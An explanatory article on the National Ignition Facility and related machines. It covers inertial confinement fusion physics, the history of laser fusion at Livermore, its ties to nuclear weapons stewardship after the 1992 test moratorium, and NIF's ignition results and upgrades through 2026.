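# The National Ignition Facility and Similar Machines: Fusion Energy Research and Nuclear Weapons Science in One Place

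## What are these facilities, and why do weapons and energy research share them?

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a very large laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. Its 192 beams enter a metal can about a centimetre long, which holds a capsule containing a fraction of a milligram of hydrogen fuel. In a successful shot, the fuel undergoes fusion, the reaction that powers the stars, and is hotter and denser than the centre of the Sun for less than a billionth of a second.

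NIF is one of several similar machines. The Z machine at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico squeezes its targets with a large pulse of electric current, the Omega laser at the University of Rochester in New York fires smaller shots far more often, and France's Laser Mégajoule is much like NIF. The three American machines belong to one programme of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, explains what NNSA wants from them in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025). The United States has held to a moratorium on nuclear explosive tests since 1992. Most of a weapon's energy comes from matter at extreme temperatures and pressures, and only purpose-built machines can produce that state in a laboratory.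 The study of matter in this state is called high-energy-density physics.

The same machines are also used for fusion energy research. The way they make fusion happen helps explain why one building can do both jobs.

### From laser pulse to burn

The usual fuel is an equal mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen. Deuterium has one neutron in its nucleus and tritium has two. When a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse, they make a helium nucleus, also called an alpha particle, and a spare neutron. The neutron carries off 14.1 million electronvolts of energy and the alpha particle 3.5 million, about a fifth of the total. Most neutrons fly straight out of the fuel. The alpha particle has an electric charge, so dense fuel stops it, and its energy gives the nearby fuel the heat needed for the burn to keep itself going.

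Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse in quantity only at tens of millions of degrees, and fuel that hot tends to fly apart. Gravity holds the Sun's fuel together, and other fusion machines use magnetic fields. Inertial confinement fusion relies only on the fuel's own inertia. The machine squeezes a small capsule of fuel so fast that a good part of the fuel burns before it can expand.

The squeezing matters more than one might guess. Fuel burns at a rate proportional to its density, $\rho$, and it stays together for a time proportional to its radius, $R$, so the fraction that burns depends on the product $\rho R$. The mass of a sphere of fuel is

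$$M = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi\rho R^3 = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi\,\frac{(\rho R)^3}{\rho^2}.$$

If $\rho R$ is held at the value a good burn requires, the mass of fuel needed falls with the square of its density, so compressing the fuel a thousandfold cuts the mass a millionfold. John Nuckolls, the Livermore weapons physicist who worked much of this out around 1960, later estimated that this compression takes at minimum a few percent of the energy needed to heat the fuel to ignition (*Early Steps Toward Inertial Fusion Energy (IFE)*, 1998). Without compression, the approach could not work for a power plant. The smallest mass that could ignite at ordinary liquid density is a few grams, according to Nuckolls (2007), in *Contributions to the Genesis and Progress of ICF*. Igniting it would take more than a billion joules, and it would explode with the force of about 100 tons of explosive.

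NIF squeezes the fuel by a method called indirect drive, which *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb et al., 2024) describes in detail. The lasers deliver one to two megajoules (MJ, millions of joules) of ultraviolet light. This is a modest amount of energy, but NIF delivers it within billionths of a second. The Laboratory for Laser Energetics, which operates Omega in Rochester, compares 2.05 MJ to the energy needed to bring two gallons of water to a boil. The beams enter the can, or hohlraum, through a hole at each end and heat the inside of its wall, which gives off X-rays at a temperature of about three and a half million degrees.

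The X-rays fill the can and strike the capsule, a hollow carbon sphere two millimetres across. A layer of frozen deuterium and tritium lines the inside of the shell, with a thin vapour of the same fuel in the middle. The shell's outer surface blasts away, and the recoil drives the rest inward, much as exhaust drives a rocket, until the shell is moving at 380 to 400 kilometres per second. At peak compression, the frozen fuel is 1,000 to 2,000 times denser than it was at the start, and the vapour has become a hot spot at roughly 50 to 70 million degrees, where fusion begins. If the alpha particles produced by fusion heat the hot spot faster than it cools by radiation, conduction and expansion, the burn spreads into the colder, denser fuel around it, and the temperature passes 100 million degrees before the fuel blows apart.

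Livermore chose the can for NIF because it helps the capsule implode evenly. The implosion must be almost perfectly even, and individual laser beams are hard to balance. The can's wall absorbs and re-emits the X-rays several times, and they cross the can about a thousand times faster than the capsule collapses, so hot and cool patches even out. Omega mostly points its beams straight at the capsule, a method called direct drive, which wastes less energy but requires better beams.

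Physicists measure a shot's performance with several quantities that are easy to confuse. The yield is the fusion energy the shot releases, in megajoules. Target gain is the yield divided by the laser energy delivered to the target. Facility gain is the yield divided by all the energy the machine draws for the shot. According to GAO, NIF's laser needs about a hundred times as much energy as it delivers, so a shot with a target gain of one has a facility gain of about 0.01.

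"Ignition" has two meanings. In the stricter physical sense, it is the point at which fusion heats the fuel faster than the fuel loses heat. The other comes from the *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997), by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The committee found that fusion researchers did not all agree on the term. It expected the yield to rise steeply once a burn took hold, and it defined ignition as a target gain above one. It also set two earlier milestones. At a gain of about 0.1, the alpha particles have doubled the temperature in the centre, and at about 0.3, the burn starts to spread into the cold fuel. A shot can therefore meet the physical definition without meeting the committee's, as one at NIF did in August 2021, sixteen months before a shot met both.

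### What the capsule shares with a hydrogen bomb

A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, works in two stages. A fission bomb goes off first, and its radiation compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel, which then burns. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam proposed the scheme in 1951, and the United States tested it at full scale in 1952 with the ten-megaton Mike explosion. Nuckolls considers Mike the first demonstration of inertial confinement fusion.

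Indirect drive deliberately resembles the design of a thermonuclear weapon. When Nuckolls first sketched the method in 1960, he did not yet know what device might supply the energy, and he called it a "non-nuclear primary", after the weapon designers' word for the fission stage. NIF's lasers fill that role today. A weapon's yield is billions of times larger, measured in megatons rather than megajoules, and a fusion capsule cannot serve as a bomb because it needs a building full of lasers to set it off. But in both cases X-rays compress fusion fuel, and a designer has to understand how radiation moves through a cavity, how matter behaves when it is that hot and dense, what spoils the symmetry of an implosion and how a burn spreads.

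That shared physics makes the research dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes. The two fields also share tools. Nuckolls made his 1960 calculations with the weapons programme's newest computer codes, and LASNEX, the program that Livermore later wrote to design fusion targets, ran on the weapons programme's supercomputers. The hohlraum, the can that holds the fuel capsule, is useful even without fusion fuel. Livermore's magazine, Science & Technology Review (1997), described it as a way to heat any physics sample evenly with X-rays that researchers can measure and model well. Researchers can put a piece of metal or plastic where the capsule would go and test the material under conditions that approach those of a nuclear explosion.

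Energy production requires much higher performance than weapons research, though. Nuckolls's first design, in 1960, had a calculated gain of ten, and his colleagues' designs over the next two years had gains of about one. He judged all of them good enough for weapons applications but too weak for energy. He estimated that a power plant would need gains of 100 to 1,000 and would fire billions of targets over its life, each costing less than a dollar. A weapons laboratory can learn a great deal from a machine that fires once a day and comes nowhere near covering the cost of its electricity. This difference largely explains why weapons laboratories ended up building the lasers.

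### Nuckolls and the thousand joules

The idea began as a plan to make electricity with hydrogen bombs. In 1957 Teller and his colleagues at Livermore were looking for peaceful uses of nuclear explosives. Nuckolls, who had joined the laboratory's bomb design division two years earlier, was asked to check whether a power plant could run on half-megaton bombs set off in a steam-filled cavern a thousand feet across. He found no economic advantage over ordinary reactors. The cavern was too big and too expensive, and each bomb needed a fission stage. So he asked how small a fusion explosion could be and still yield useful energy, and whether anything other than a fission bomb could ignite it.

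By 1960, Nuckolls had worked out a design in which X-rays in a tiny hohlraum would implode about a milligram of fuel. He put the energy required at around 1 megajoule (MJ), and one detailed calculation used 5 MJ to release 50 MJ. He considered particle beams, plasma jets and pellet guns as the energy source. In July 1960, Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratory announced the first working laser, which could in principle focus its light through a small hole from several metres away. In 1961, Nuckolls wrote to Livermore's director, John Foster, proposing a "thermonuclear engine" that would burn a series of tiny fusion explosions as a car engine burns petrol.

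Hardly anyone took it seriously as a source of energy. Colleagues called his stream of classified memos "Nuckolls' Nickel Novels". Foster started a small laser fusion programme under the physicist Ray Kidder in 1962 because possible weapons applications seemed to justify it. Nuckolls later wrote that it was fortunate the weapons programme had been willing to pay.

Nearly all the calculations stayed secret for the next decade. In 1970 Nuckolls asked the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran both the weapons complex and civilian reactor research, to release part of them. He argued that the version he wanted to publish, direct drive on a bare droplet of fuel, revealed nothing about how weapons work because it had no hohlraum. The commission agreed to most of his request. According to Physics Today, the first official statement that lasers could implode a pellet apparently came in congressional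 testimony in November 1971, and in 1972 Nuckolls and three Livermore colleagues published the theory in *Nature*.

Indirect drive, the approach that most resembles a weapon and the one Livermore later came to rely on, remained classified for years longer. In 1976, shortly after Livermore's first laser-driven hohlraum targets worked, the Soviet physicist Leonid Rudakov visited and described his idea for an indirect-drive target powered by electrical pulses. His hosts could not tell him that they had been doing similar calculations since 1960.

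The much lower estimate of about a thousand joules dates from the early 1970s and was for the declassified direct-drive droplet. Keith Brueckner, scientific leader of the private company KMS Fusion, had estimated that a one-kilojoule laser could produce a kilojoule of fusion energy. Nuckolls's group checked this with LASNEX and got a similar result. In 1973 Nuckolls, Emmett and Wood reported in *Laser-induced thermonuclear fusion* that less than a kilojoule might be enough for a target gain of one, and that 100 kilojoules might produce net electricity if the laser were far more efficient than the glass lasers of the day. They added that the predicted gains were "probably upper limits". The calculations assumed a perfectly spherical implosion and an ideally shaped laser pulse, and the results were very sensitive to instabilities that nobody yet understood.

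The numbers still gave Nuckolls and his allies what he calls a strong impetus for a ten-kilojoule laser, and by 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission had raised spending on laser fusion more than tenfold in three years. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Inverse that the power-plant ideas of that decade depended on fusion being a lot easier than it is. A laser first reached a target gain above one in 2022, using about two million joules. The 1960 estimate was far closer to that figure than the 1973 estimate, though the comparison is rough because the targets were of different kinds.

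Livermore learned how hard the problem was by building ever larger lasers. Science & Technology Review (2025) starts the series with Janus, at ten joules. Shiva, with 20 beams and ten kilojoules, ran in the late 1970s and immediately had problems. Its intense infrared light caused instabilities in the plasma inside the hohlraum, which reflected light back out and produced very energetic electrons. The electrons heated the fuel too early, making it harder to compress. Light of a shorter wavelength solved the problem, but converting the light was expensive, and the next laser, Nova, had to give up ten of its planned 20 beams to pay for it. Nova came fully into operation in the mid-1980s and delivered about 30 kilojoules. It was good for studying hohlraums but could not achieve ignition.

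The laboratories also tested the idea with real bombs. In a series of underground nuclear tests called Halite and Centurion, Livermore and Los Alamos studied the implosion of smaller and smaller fuel capsules. The detailed results are still secret, so outsiders cannot check the account given by Nuckolls, who helped to start the work. He says that the results greatly increased confidence in laser fusion and that the government would obviously not have built NIF if they had been unfavorable.

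### The end of testing

By the late 1980s Livermore estimated that ignition would need a laser of about ten megajoules, which might cost billions of dollars. Nuckolls, who became the laboratory's director in 1988, says this was too expensive for both energy research and the weapons programme, which would have got more from a billion dollars spent on nuclear tests. As long as the United States could test weapons under the Nevada desert, a laboratory substitute had to compete with those tests on cost.

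Two developments changed this, the first of them technical. By 1992, researchers had calculated that better target designs would ignite with a laser of one to two megajoules, and new laser technology was expected to cut the cost of such a laser to about a billion dollars. In May of that year, Nuckolls proposed a National Ignition Facility to the Secretary of Energy, James Watkins. Watkins told him, "You should be ashamed!" He was struggling at the time to fund a shrinking weapons complex.

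The second was political. Later in 1992 Congress voted to suspend nuclear testing, and in November the country elected Bill Clinton, who opposed testing. Nuckolls saw at once that this strengthened the case for his laser. On 6 January 1993 he and the heads of Los Alamos and Sandia wrote to Watkins asking him to approve NIF to support the weapons programme in an era without tests. Nine days later, in his last week in office, Watkins formally declared that the government needed such a facility and released money for its design.

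In July 1993 President Clinton extended the moratorium on nuclear testing, and Congress then directed the Department of Energy to set up a programme to preserve the country's competence in nuclear weapons. This became known as stockpile stewardship, which meant keeping the weapons reliable through inspection, laboratory experiments and computer simulation instead of explosive tests. In August 1995 Clinton announced that the United States would seek a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) followed in September 1996. The United States was among the first to sign it, but the treaty has still not entered into force.

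Stewardship was one of the political conditions for that treaty. In the 1995 statement, which the National Research Council quotes at length, Clinton said that the Secretary of Energy and the directors of the weapons laboratories had assured him they could maintain the arsenal without testing through the stewardship programme. He said that if they lost confidence in a critical weapon, he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test again. Clinton was relying on the judgement of laboratories that also wanted new machines, which gave their requests considerable weight.

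Livermore had wanted an ignition laser for decades, and Nuckolls had already proposed NIF by name, before Congress voted to stop nuclear testing. This suggests that the test ban did not by itself create the need for NIF, but it did provide a sponsor with a reason to pay for it. Nuckolls is not a neutral witness, since he campaigned for the laser throughout, but his account of this point is less flattering to the project than the official one, which makes it easier to believe.

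### Who pays, and what they say it is for

NIF is an NNSA facility, funded through the agency's Office of Defense Programs. The contractor that manages Livermore for the government runs NIF's day-to-day operations. The weapons budget paid for laser fusion research long before NIF existed. After the 1973 oil shock, Livermore formally added commercial power to the goals of its laser programme, but the programme received no significant energy funding, while its weapons funding rose to more than $100 million a year.

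NIF's estimated cost was $1.148 billion when construction began in 1997, but by 1999 it was clear that the project would cost far more. GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000) reported a new official estimate of $3.3 billion and a six-year delay, which it blamed on poor management at Livermore and weak oversight by the Department of Energy. With research and development included, it put the total closer to $4 billion. NNSA completed construction in March 2009. The journalist David Kramer gives the final cost as $3.5 billion; published totals differ partly because some leave out the research needed to make the laser work. NNSA's 2023 plan set aside another $302 million for repairs at NIF, and the agency expects a further upgrade to cost between $470 million and $1 billion.

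In *Nuke Agency Needs Budget Accountability*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, recalls that officials promoted NIF to Congress in 1995 as a critical element in keeping the stockpile safe and reliable without tests. Energy was also a stated goal from the beginning. At a ceremony in Livermore in early 1993, within months of the letter to Watkins, Nuckolls said that the goal for thirty years had been ignition "both for weapons physics applications, and to harness fusion for civil power". The two statements are consistent, but Nuckolls gave both purposes, while the case made to Congress, which controlled the funding, emphasized weapons.

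The National Research Council committee called stewardship NIF's primary role. It pointed out that a glass laser pumped by flash lamps is too inefficient ever to drive a power plant, but NIF could help energy research by showing that ignition is possible and helping engineers work out what a practical plant would need. The committee also expected NIF to serve basic science, such as the study of supernovae and the physics of stars, and to draw scientists from around the world.

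Attracting new scientists matters to the weapons programme too, because people who have never seen a nuclear test will have to look after weapons that they cannot test. In 2001, GAO's *Department of Energy* listed attracting new scientists among NIF's expected contributions to stewardship. In a talk to NIF's users, Brunton (2026) presented projects on white dwarf stars and planetary science, and named training a new generation of high-energy-density scientists among the facility's priorities for the coming decade.

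Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory presents NIF's planned upgrade as useful for both weapons and energy research. The upgrade would add laser glass to empty slots in NIF's amplifiers and raise the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 2.6 MJ, which could allow fusion yields above 30 MJ. In its annual report (2026), the laboratory justifies the project by the weapons physics it would let researchers study, including a wider range of the conditions inside a thermonuclear detonation. In the laboratory's magazine, Science & Technology Review, Annie Kritcher, the lead designer of the 2022 ignition shot, says the upgrade will help determine what a successor to NIF would need for both high-energy-density science and fusion energy.

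## What did the 2022 ignition experiment achieve, and what has followed?

On 5 December 2022, NIF fired 2.05 MJ of ultraviolet light at a target, and the fuel released about 3.15 MJ of fusion energy, a target gain of 1.5. No laboratory had passed a gain of one before with any kind of fusion machine. The capsule held 220 micrograms of frozen deuterium and tritium, and according to Abu-Shawareb (2024), only 4.3 percent of the fuel fused. Burning all of it would have released more than 70 MJ.

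No instrument captures the fusion energy directly, so the NIF team counts neutrons. Each fusion frees one neutron and 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The team counted $1.12\times10^{18}$ neutrons, give or take about 5 percent, which gives

$$1.12\times10^{18}\times 17.6\ \text{MeV}\approx 3.16\ \text{MJ}.$$

Part of the neutron count came from zirconium foils, which become radioactive when fast neutrons hit them. The rest came from a spectrometer that uses a magnet to sort the charged particles that neutrons knock out of a thin foil. Both methods measure neutrons that leave the target at nearly full speed. The team added about 12 percent for neutrons that lose energy in collisions with the dense fuel on their way out. As a check, it measured the extra X-rays from the hohlraum, which the burning fuel reheats. The X-ray measurement agreed with a yield of 3.1 MJ, but the team had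 calibrated this method against earlier yields, so the check was not fully independent. The yield exceeded the laser energy by more than 1 MJ, and the published uncertainty is only 0.16 MJ, so measurement error cannot explain the result.

### The shot that ignited first

An earlier shot, on 8 August 2021, had already met the stricter physical definition of ignition. *Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, Acree and Adams, 2022) reported a yield of 1.37 MJ from 1.92 MJ of laser light, a target gain of 0.72. The NIF team later lowered both figures slightly, to 1.3 MJ and 1.89 MJ, because neutrons had disturbed the instruments that measure the laser's energy.

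The claim of ignition rests on the Lawson criterion, a test of the balance between heating and cooling that the British physicist John Lawson published in 1957. For each gram of fuel in the hot spot, the balance is

$$c\,\frac{dT}{dt}=f_\alpha Q_\alpha-f_B Q_B-Q_e-\frac{p}{m}\frac{dV}{dt}.$$

The left side is the rate at which the fuel heats up, where $T$ is its temperature and $c$ its heat capacity. $Q_\alpha$ is the power that fusion gives to alpha particles, and $f_\alpha$ is the share of that power that stays in the hot spot, typically 70 to 80 percent. $Q_B$ is the power the fuel loses as X-rays. The factor $f_B$ rises above one if material from the capsule contaminates the fuel, because heavier atoms radiate more. $Q_e$ is the heat that electrons carry away into colder fuel. The last term is mechanical work, where $p$ is the pressure, $m$ the mass and $V$ the volume of the hot spot.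 This work heats the fuel while the capsule collapses and cools it once the fuel expands.

At about 50 million degrees, alpha heating balances the X-ray losses. Conduction and expansion also cool the fuel, so balancing all the losses takes a higher temperature. If alpha heating exceeds the total losses for long enough, the fuel gets hotter and fuses faster, which heats it further and causes a runaway rise in temperature within tens of trillionths of a second.

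Physicists have developed several versions of this test for imploding capsules, and the August shot passed nine of them. In one version, any score above one means ignition. Two of NIF's best shots from early 2021 scored below 0.4, the August shot scored 2.8, and the December 2022 shot scored 3.7. The raw measurements also suggest runaway heating. The August shot used about as much laser energy as the shots a few months earlier, but its fuel was nearly twice as hot. Its yield was eight times the previous record and more than twice what the team had expected.

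The Lawson criterion does not account for energy lost before it reaches the fuel, so a shot can ignite and still return less energy than the laser delivered. To apply the criterion, the team also has to infer the hot spot's pressure and energy from images and neutron measurements, whereas it can calculate target gain from the yield and the laser energy alone. The December shot was a larger burn in a physical regime NIF had already reached, but its result was much easier to verify, and it also met the National Research Council's 1997 definition of ignition.

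### Eleven years of attempts

*Key NIC milestones*, a planning document for NIF's first push for ignition, the National Ignition Campaign, set a goal of reaching a target gain of one between April and June 2012, more than ten years before NIF achieved it. The campaign began experiments on capsules with a frozen fuel layer in June 2011. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory show that its best yield was about 2.5 kilojoules, little more than a thousandth of the laser energy.

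Instability was a large part of the problem. When a light material pushes on a denser one, small ripples at the boundary grow into fingers. An imploding capsule goes through this twice, first when hot gas drives the shell inward and again when the hot spot slows the shell down. The fingers can carry capsule material into the hot spot, where it radiates heat away and makes ignition harder. Almost any flaw can start them, including a pit in the capsule's surface, the glass tube through which the fuel enters, and the plastic membrane, only 45 billionths of a metre thick, that holds the capsule in place.

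The implosions were also lopsided. If one side of the shell arrives early, the hot spot moves or flattens, and some of the shell's kinetic energy never becomes heat. The helium gas in the hohlraum also scattered part of the laser light back out.

The first big improvement came from raising the laser's power in the opening few nanoseconds (billionths of a second) of the pulse. This heated the fuel early and made it harder to compress, but slowed the growth of the ripples. Yields rose tenfold, to about 25 kilojoules.

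Starting in 2014, researchers cut the amount of helium in the hohlraum. One of the main kinds of scattering almost disappeared, and the capsule received 15 percent more energy. But the helium had been holding back the hohlraum's wall, which turns to plasma under the beams and expands into their path. Diamond capsules helped solve this problem. Diamond is about three times as dense as the plastic used before, so the shell can be thinner for the same mass, and the laser pulse can be shorter. The implosion took 7 or 8 nanoseconds instead of 12 to 16, so the wall had less time to expand. With diamond capsules and other changes, the yield reached about 55 kilojoules.

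Next, designers made the capsule larger so that it would absorb more energy, while trying to keep the shell just as fast. The larger diamond shells had unexpected voids and pits and were harder to implode evenly. To correct the shape, the team slightly changed the wavelength of some beams, which transfers energy from one group of beams to another where they cross. In early 2021 these shots produced up to 170 kilojoules of fusion energy.

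The shot of August 2021 combined several further changes. The tube that fills the capsule was two micrometres across instead of five, and manufacturers removed many of the capsule's defects. Smaller holes at the ends of the hohlraum let fewer X-rays escape, and the team used the energy saved to keep the laser on longer at the end of the pulse. The shell begins to spread out and lose pressure once the laser switches off, so reducing the time between switch-off and peak compression squeezes the fuel harder.

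The team then fired five similar shots, which showed that the result was still very sensitive to small differences in the laser and the capsules. Uneven compression could cut performance by a factor of about two, and mixing by a factor of about five.

For the next design, the researchers tried to leave more room for error. They made the capsule's shell about 7 percent thicker, which would hold the fuel together longer but took more energy to drive. Laser engineers had spent years preparing to supply that energy, and new shields that protected the final optics from debris allowed NIF to raise its laser energy from 1.9 to 2.05 MJ. They kept peak power at 440 trillion watts to avoid damaging the optics, so the extra energy came from a longer pulse.

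The first test of the new design, in September 2022, yielded only 1.2 MJ. The hot spot was flattened, partly because the team had limited the wavelength adjustment for safety on a first attempt. Simulations suggested that a round implosion would release at least two and a half times as much energy. The team adjusted the beams and the pulse for the second test, which was the December shot.

Before the 2022 shot, a statistical model trained on earlier NIF experiments had predicted an average yield of around 2.5 MJ. It was the first NIF shot for which the team had predicted a significant chance of a gain above one. The capsule had fewer surface pits than the August 2021 capsule (70 compared with 269) but more specks of a tungsten compound (over 400 compared with 15). The shot succeeded despite these flaws, which suggests that the thicker shell and extra laser energy had provided some of the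 margin the designers wanted.

### Higher yields, uneven repeats

NIF had passed a gain of one six times by November 2024, according to *Ignition and the Path Toward an Inertial Fusion Energy Future* (2025), a webinar from HDIAC, a US Defense Department information centre. The webinar gives the sixth yield as more than 3.8 MJ, while a later list in *Igniting the future breakthroughs in inertial confinement fusion*, from the Polish plasma physics institute IFPiLM, gives it as 4.1 MJ. In 2025, Livermore set two new records for target gain, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported a shot with windows cut into the hohlraum.

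| Date | Laser energy (MJ) | Yield (MJ) | Target gain | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 8 August 2021 | 1.89 | 1.3 | 0.7 | Abu-Shawareb |
| 19 September 2022 | 2.05 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Abu-Shawareb |
| 5 December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 | HDIAC |
| 30 July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 | HDIAC |
| September 2023 | not given | not given | about 1 | Abu-Shawareb |
| 8 October 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 | HDIAC |
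| 30 October 2023 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.5 | HDIAC |
| 10 February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.3 | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory |
| 18 November 2024 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1.9 | IFPiLM |
| 23 February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 | R&D World |
| 7 April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.13 | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory |
| 22 June 2025 | not given | 2.4 | not given | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| 1 October 2025 | not given | 3.6 | not given | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory |

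The 8.6 MJ shot was still the record in spring 2026. Vincent Tang, who heads Livermore's laser directorate, cited it at a February meeting (Evangelista, 2026, *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*), and the April review *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) also lists it as the record.

Yields have risen a lot since 2022, but results are still erratic. The July and September 2023 shots both repeated the December 2022 experiment, but July's gain was nearly twice September's, which was about one. Three shots with 2.2 MJ of laser energy produced 3.4, 5.2 and 4.1 MJ, in that order. HDIAC's list of successes omits the September 2023 shot, so such lists make NIF look more consistent than it is. Annie Kritcher, the lead designer, has said that shots with problems can still produce more than a megajoule, according to Power Technology's *US scientists achieve repeated nuclear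 fusion ignition for the first time*. That is an advance on the years before 2021, when no shot came close to a megajoule.

Published counts of NIF's ignition successes also differ slightly. *Lighting a Star on Earth—Again and Again* (American Physical Society, 2025), a Livermore press release for a November 2025 physics meeting, says that NIF had repeated ignition ten times since December 2022, which would make eleven successes including the first. The successes that Livermore and others have described individually total ten, including the first.

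Near the threshold for ignition, small changes have large effects because the runaway heating that makes high yields possible also magnifies flaws. The July 2023 repeat of the December 2022 shot used a cleaner capsule and produced 23 percent more energy from the same laser energy.

A change to the capsule's tungsten led to the 2025 records. Designers add a little tungsten to the diamond shell to stop penetrating X-rays from heating the fuel too early. In earlier capsules, the tungsten formed a distinct layer, and simulations showed that capsule material mixed into the fuel at the edge of that layer. In the new capsules, the tungsten concentration rises and then falls gradually over about six micrometres. According to Science & Technology Review's *The Future of Ignition* (2025), designers and manufacturers worked together for years to make a capsule that met the specifications. NIF's director,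 Gordon Brunton, says that the new design seems to tolerate mixing better and is now preferred for most ignition campaigns.

The first shot to exceed a gain of two with this design produced 5.0 MJ in February 2025, and a retest in April produced 8.6 MJ with less than 2 percent more laser energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attributes the improvement to a better target and more accurate laser delivery. The 70 percent increase is encouraging for the design's potential, but such a large difference between similar shots makes the record a poor guide to the next shot's yield.

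A shot in June 2025 also tested the design's tolerance for windows in the hohlraum, which Los Alamos cut so that X-rays could escape and strike samples outside for weapons research. Such windows can disrupt the implosion's energy supply and symmetry, but the capsule still ignited and yielded 2.4 MJ. It is hard to say how much the windows reduced the yield, because the laser energy is undisclosed and ordinary shots vary so much.

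Livermore is also testing heavier shells. A heavier shell holds the burning fuel together longer, but it moves more slowly for a given push, and if it is too slow the fuel will not ignite. The team has been looking for the best balance between mass and speed with 2.2 MJ of laser energy. As of the November 2025 meeting, it planned to combine heavier shells with the gradual tungsten profile. The 8.6 MJ record did not use NIF's full laser energy, so the combination could plausibly produce a higher yield.

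### Breakeven and one percent

The December 2022 shot produced more energy than the laser delivered to the target, which news reports described as a breakthrough. Other reports correctly said that it returned about 1 percent of its energy, because they counted the electricity used to run the laser.

Target gain counts only the laser light that reaches the target:

$$\frac{3.15\ \text{MJ}}{2.05\ \text{MJ}}\approx1.5.$$

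This is what physicists mean by "scientific breakeven". Facility gain counts the electricity. Omar Hurricane (2023), in *How ignition and target gain > 1 was achieved in inertial fusion*, put the electricity that charges NIF's capacitor banks for one shot at 300 to 400 MJ. On that basis, the facility gain was

$$\frac{3.15\ \text{MJ}}{300\text{–}400\ \text{MJ}}\approx0.008\text{–}0.011,$$

or about 1 percent. The same sums for the April 2025 record give a target gain of

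$$\frac{8.6\ \text{MJ}}{2.08\ \text{MJ}}\approx4.1$$

and a facility gain of

$$\frac{8.6\ \text{MJ}}{300\text{–}400\ \text{MJ}}\approx0.022\text{–}0.029,$$

or between 2 and 3 percent. The rougher rule that NIF uses a hundred times as much energy as its laser delivers would give 1.5 percent for 2022 and 4.1 percent for 2025. A fusion design paper for the company Pacific Fusion, *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025), gives NIF a facility gain of 1.6 percent. That fits the 5.2 MJ shot of February 2024 if the machine drew about 325 MJ.

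Most of the loss happens in the laser. The amplifiers turn hundreds of megajoules of electricity into about 4 MJ of infrared light, and about half of that remains after conversion to ultraviolet. Further losses follow inside the target. The NIF team also calculates gain for the capsule and for the fuel alone, and these figures show how little of the energy reaches the fuel. For the December 2022 shot:

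| Input counted | Energy in (MJ) | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Electricity for the shot | 300–400 | about 0.01 |
| Laser light delivered to the target | 2.05 | 1.5 |
| X-rays absorbed by the capsule | about 0.26 | 12 |
| Work done in compressing the fuel | about 0.018 | about 170 |

The fuel released about 170 times the energy spent on squeezing it, but this yield was only about a hundredth of the electricity the whole facility used. The fuel figure is more informative for studying the burn, while the facility figure matters more for selling electricity. Even the facility figure overstates the electrical return, because the yield comes out as neutrons, X-rays and debris and would still have to be turned into electricity.

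Target gain and facility gain both rose by a factor of about 2.7 from 2022 to 2025. Almost all of this came from better targets and better use of the same laser energy, with no real change in the laser's efficiency. Such improvements cannot bring NIF to a facility gain of one, because that would require a yield of 300 to 400 MJ, several times the energy in all the fuel in the 2022 capsule. Abu-Shawareb also notes that designers chose NIF's laser and targets for the best chance of ignition, without trying to optimize them for energy production.

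### Worn optics and a bigger laser

Since the record, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has had to lower NIF's maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ, roughly the level of the August 2021 shot, to limit further damage to the optics. Each of the 192 beams passes through a one-ton module of optics at the edge of the target chamber, and these modules have suffered about 20 years of wear. The laboratory also found a source of debris that particularly affects 32 of the beams.

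Brunton blames delayed maintenance funding, which kept NIF from dealing with known risks in time. In February 2026 he said that engineers understood the damage, had demonstrated solutions and were halfway through refurbishing the 32 worst modules. NIF planned to return to 2.05 MJ between July and September 2026 and to assess a return to 2.2 MJ during fiscal year 2027. The other 160 modules would take a few more years. Brunton expected to finish all the refurbishments, including work on amplifiers and control systems, by fiscal year 2031 if funding arrived.

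Ignition is still possible under the reduced limit on laser energy. One shot in October 2023 reached a gain of 1.3 with 1.9 MJ, before the improved capsules existed. But the limit leaves less margin for error, because yields depend strongly on laser energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) considers higher energy important for consistent results, which users need to expose equipment to a predictable dose of neutrons. The limit also delays attempts to combine the best capsule design with the full 2.2 MJ.

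While these repairs continue, NNSA is planning the upgrade to 2.6 MJ, which it calls the Enhanced Fusion Yield Capability. The Department of Energy approved the need for the project in September 2024. NNSA (2026) announced in April that the project had passed the next formal stage, Critical Decision-1, which completes the conceptual design. Brunton expects the upgraded laser to begin operating in 2032 if the project receives the necessary funding.

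The upgrade will add energy mainly by making the pulse longer. Designers initially considered peak powers of 500 to 600 trillion watts and as much as 3 MJ, but nobody knows exactly how much the optics can withstand. The approved designs limit the power to 450 trillion watts, about the same as in the April 2025 shot. Kritcher's team could use the extra energy to drive a thicker shell or to keep pushing the shell until later in the implosion.

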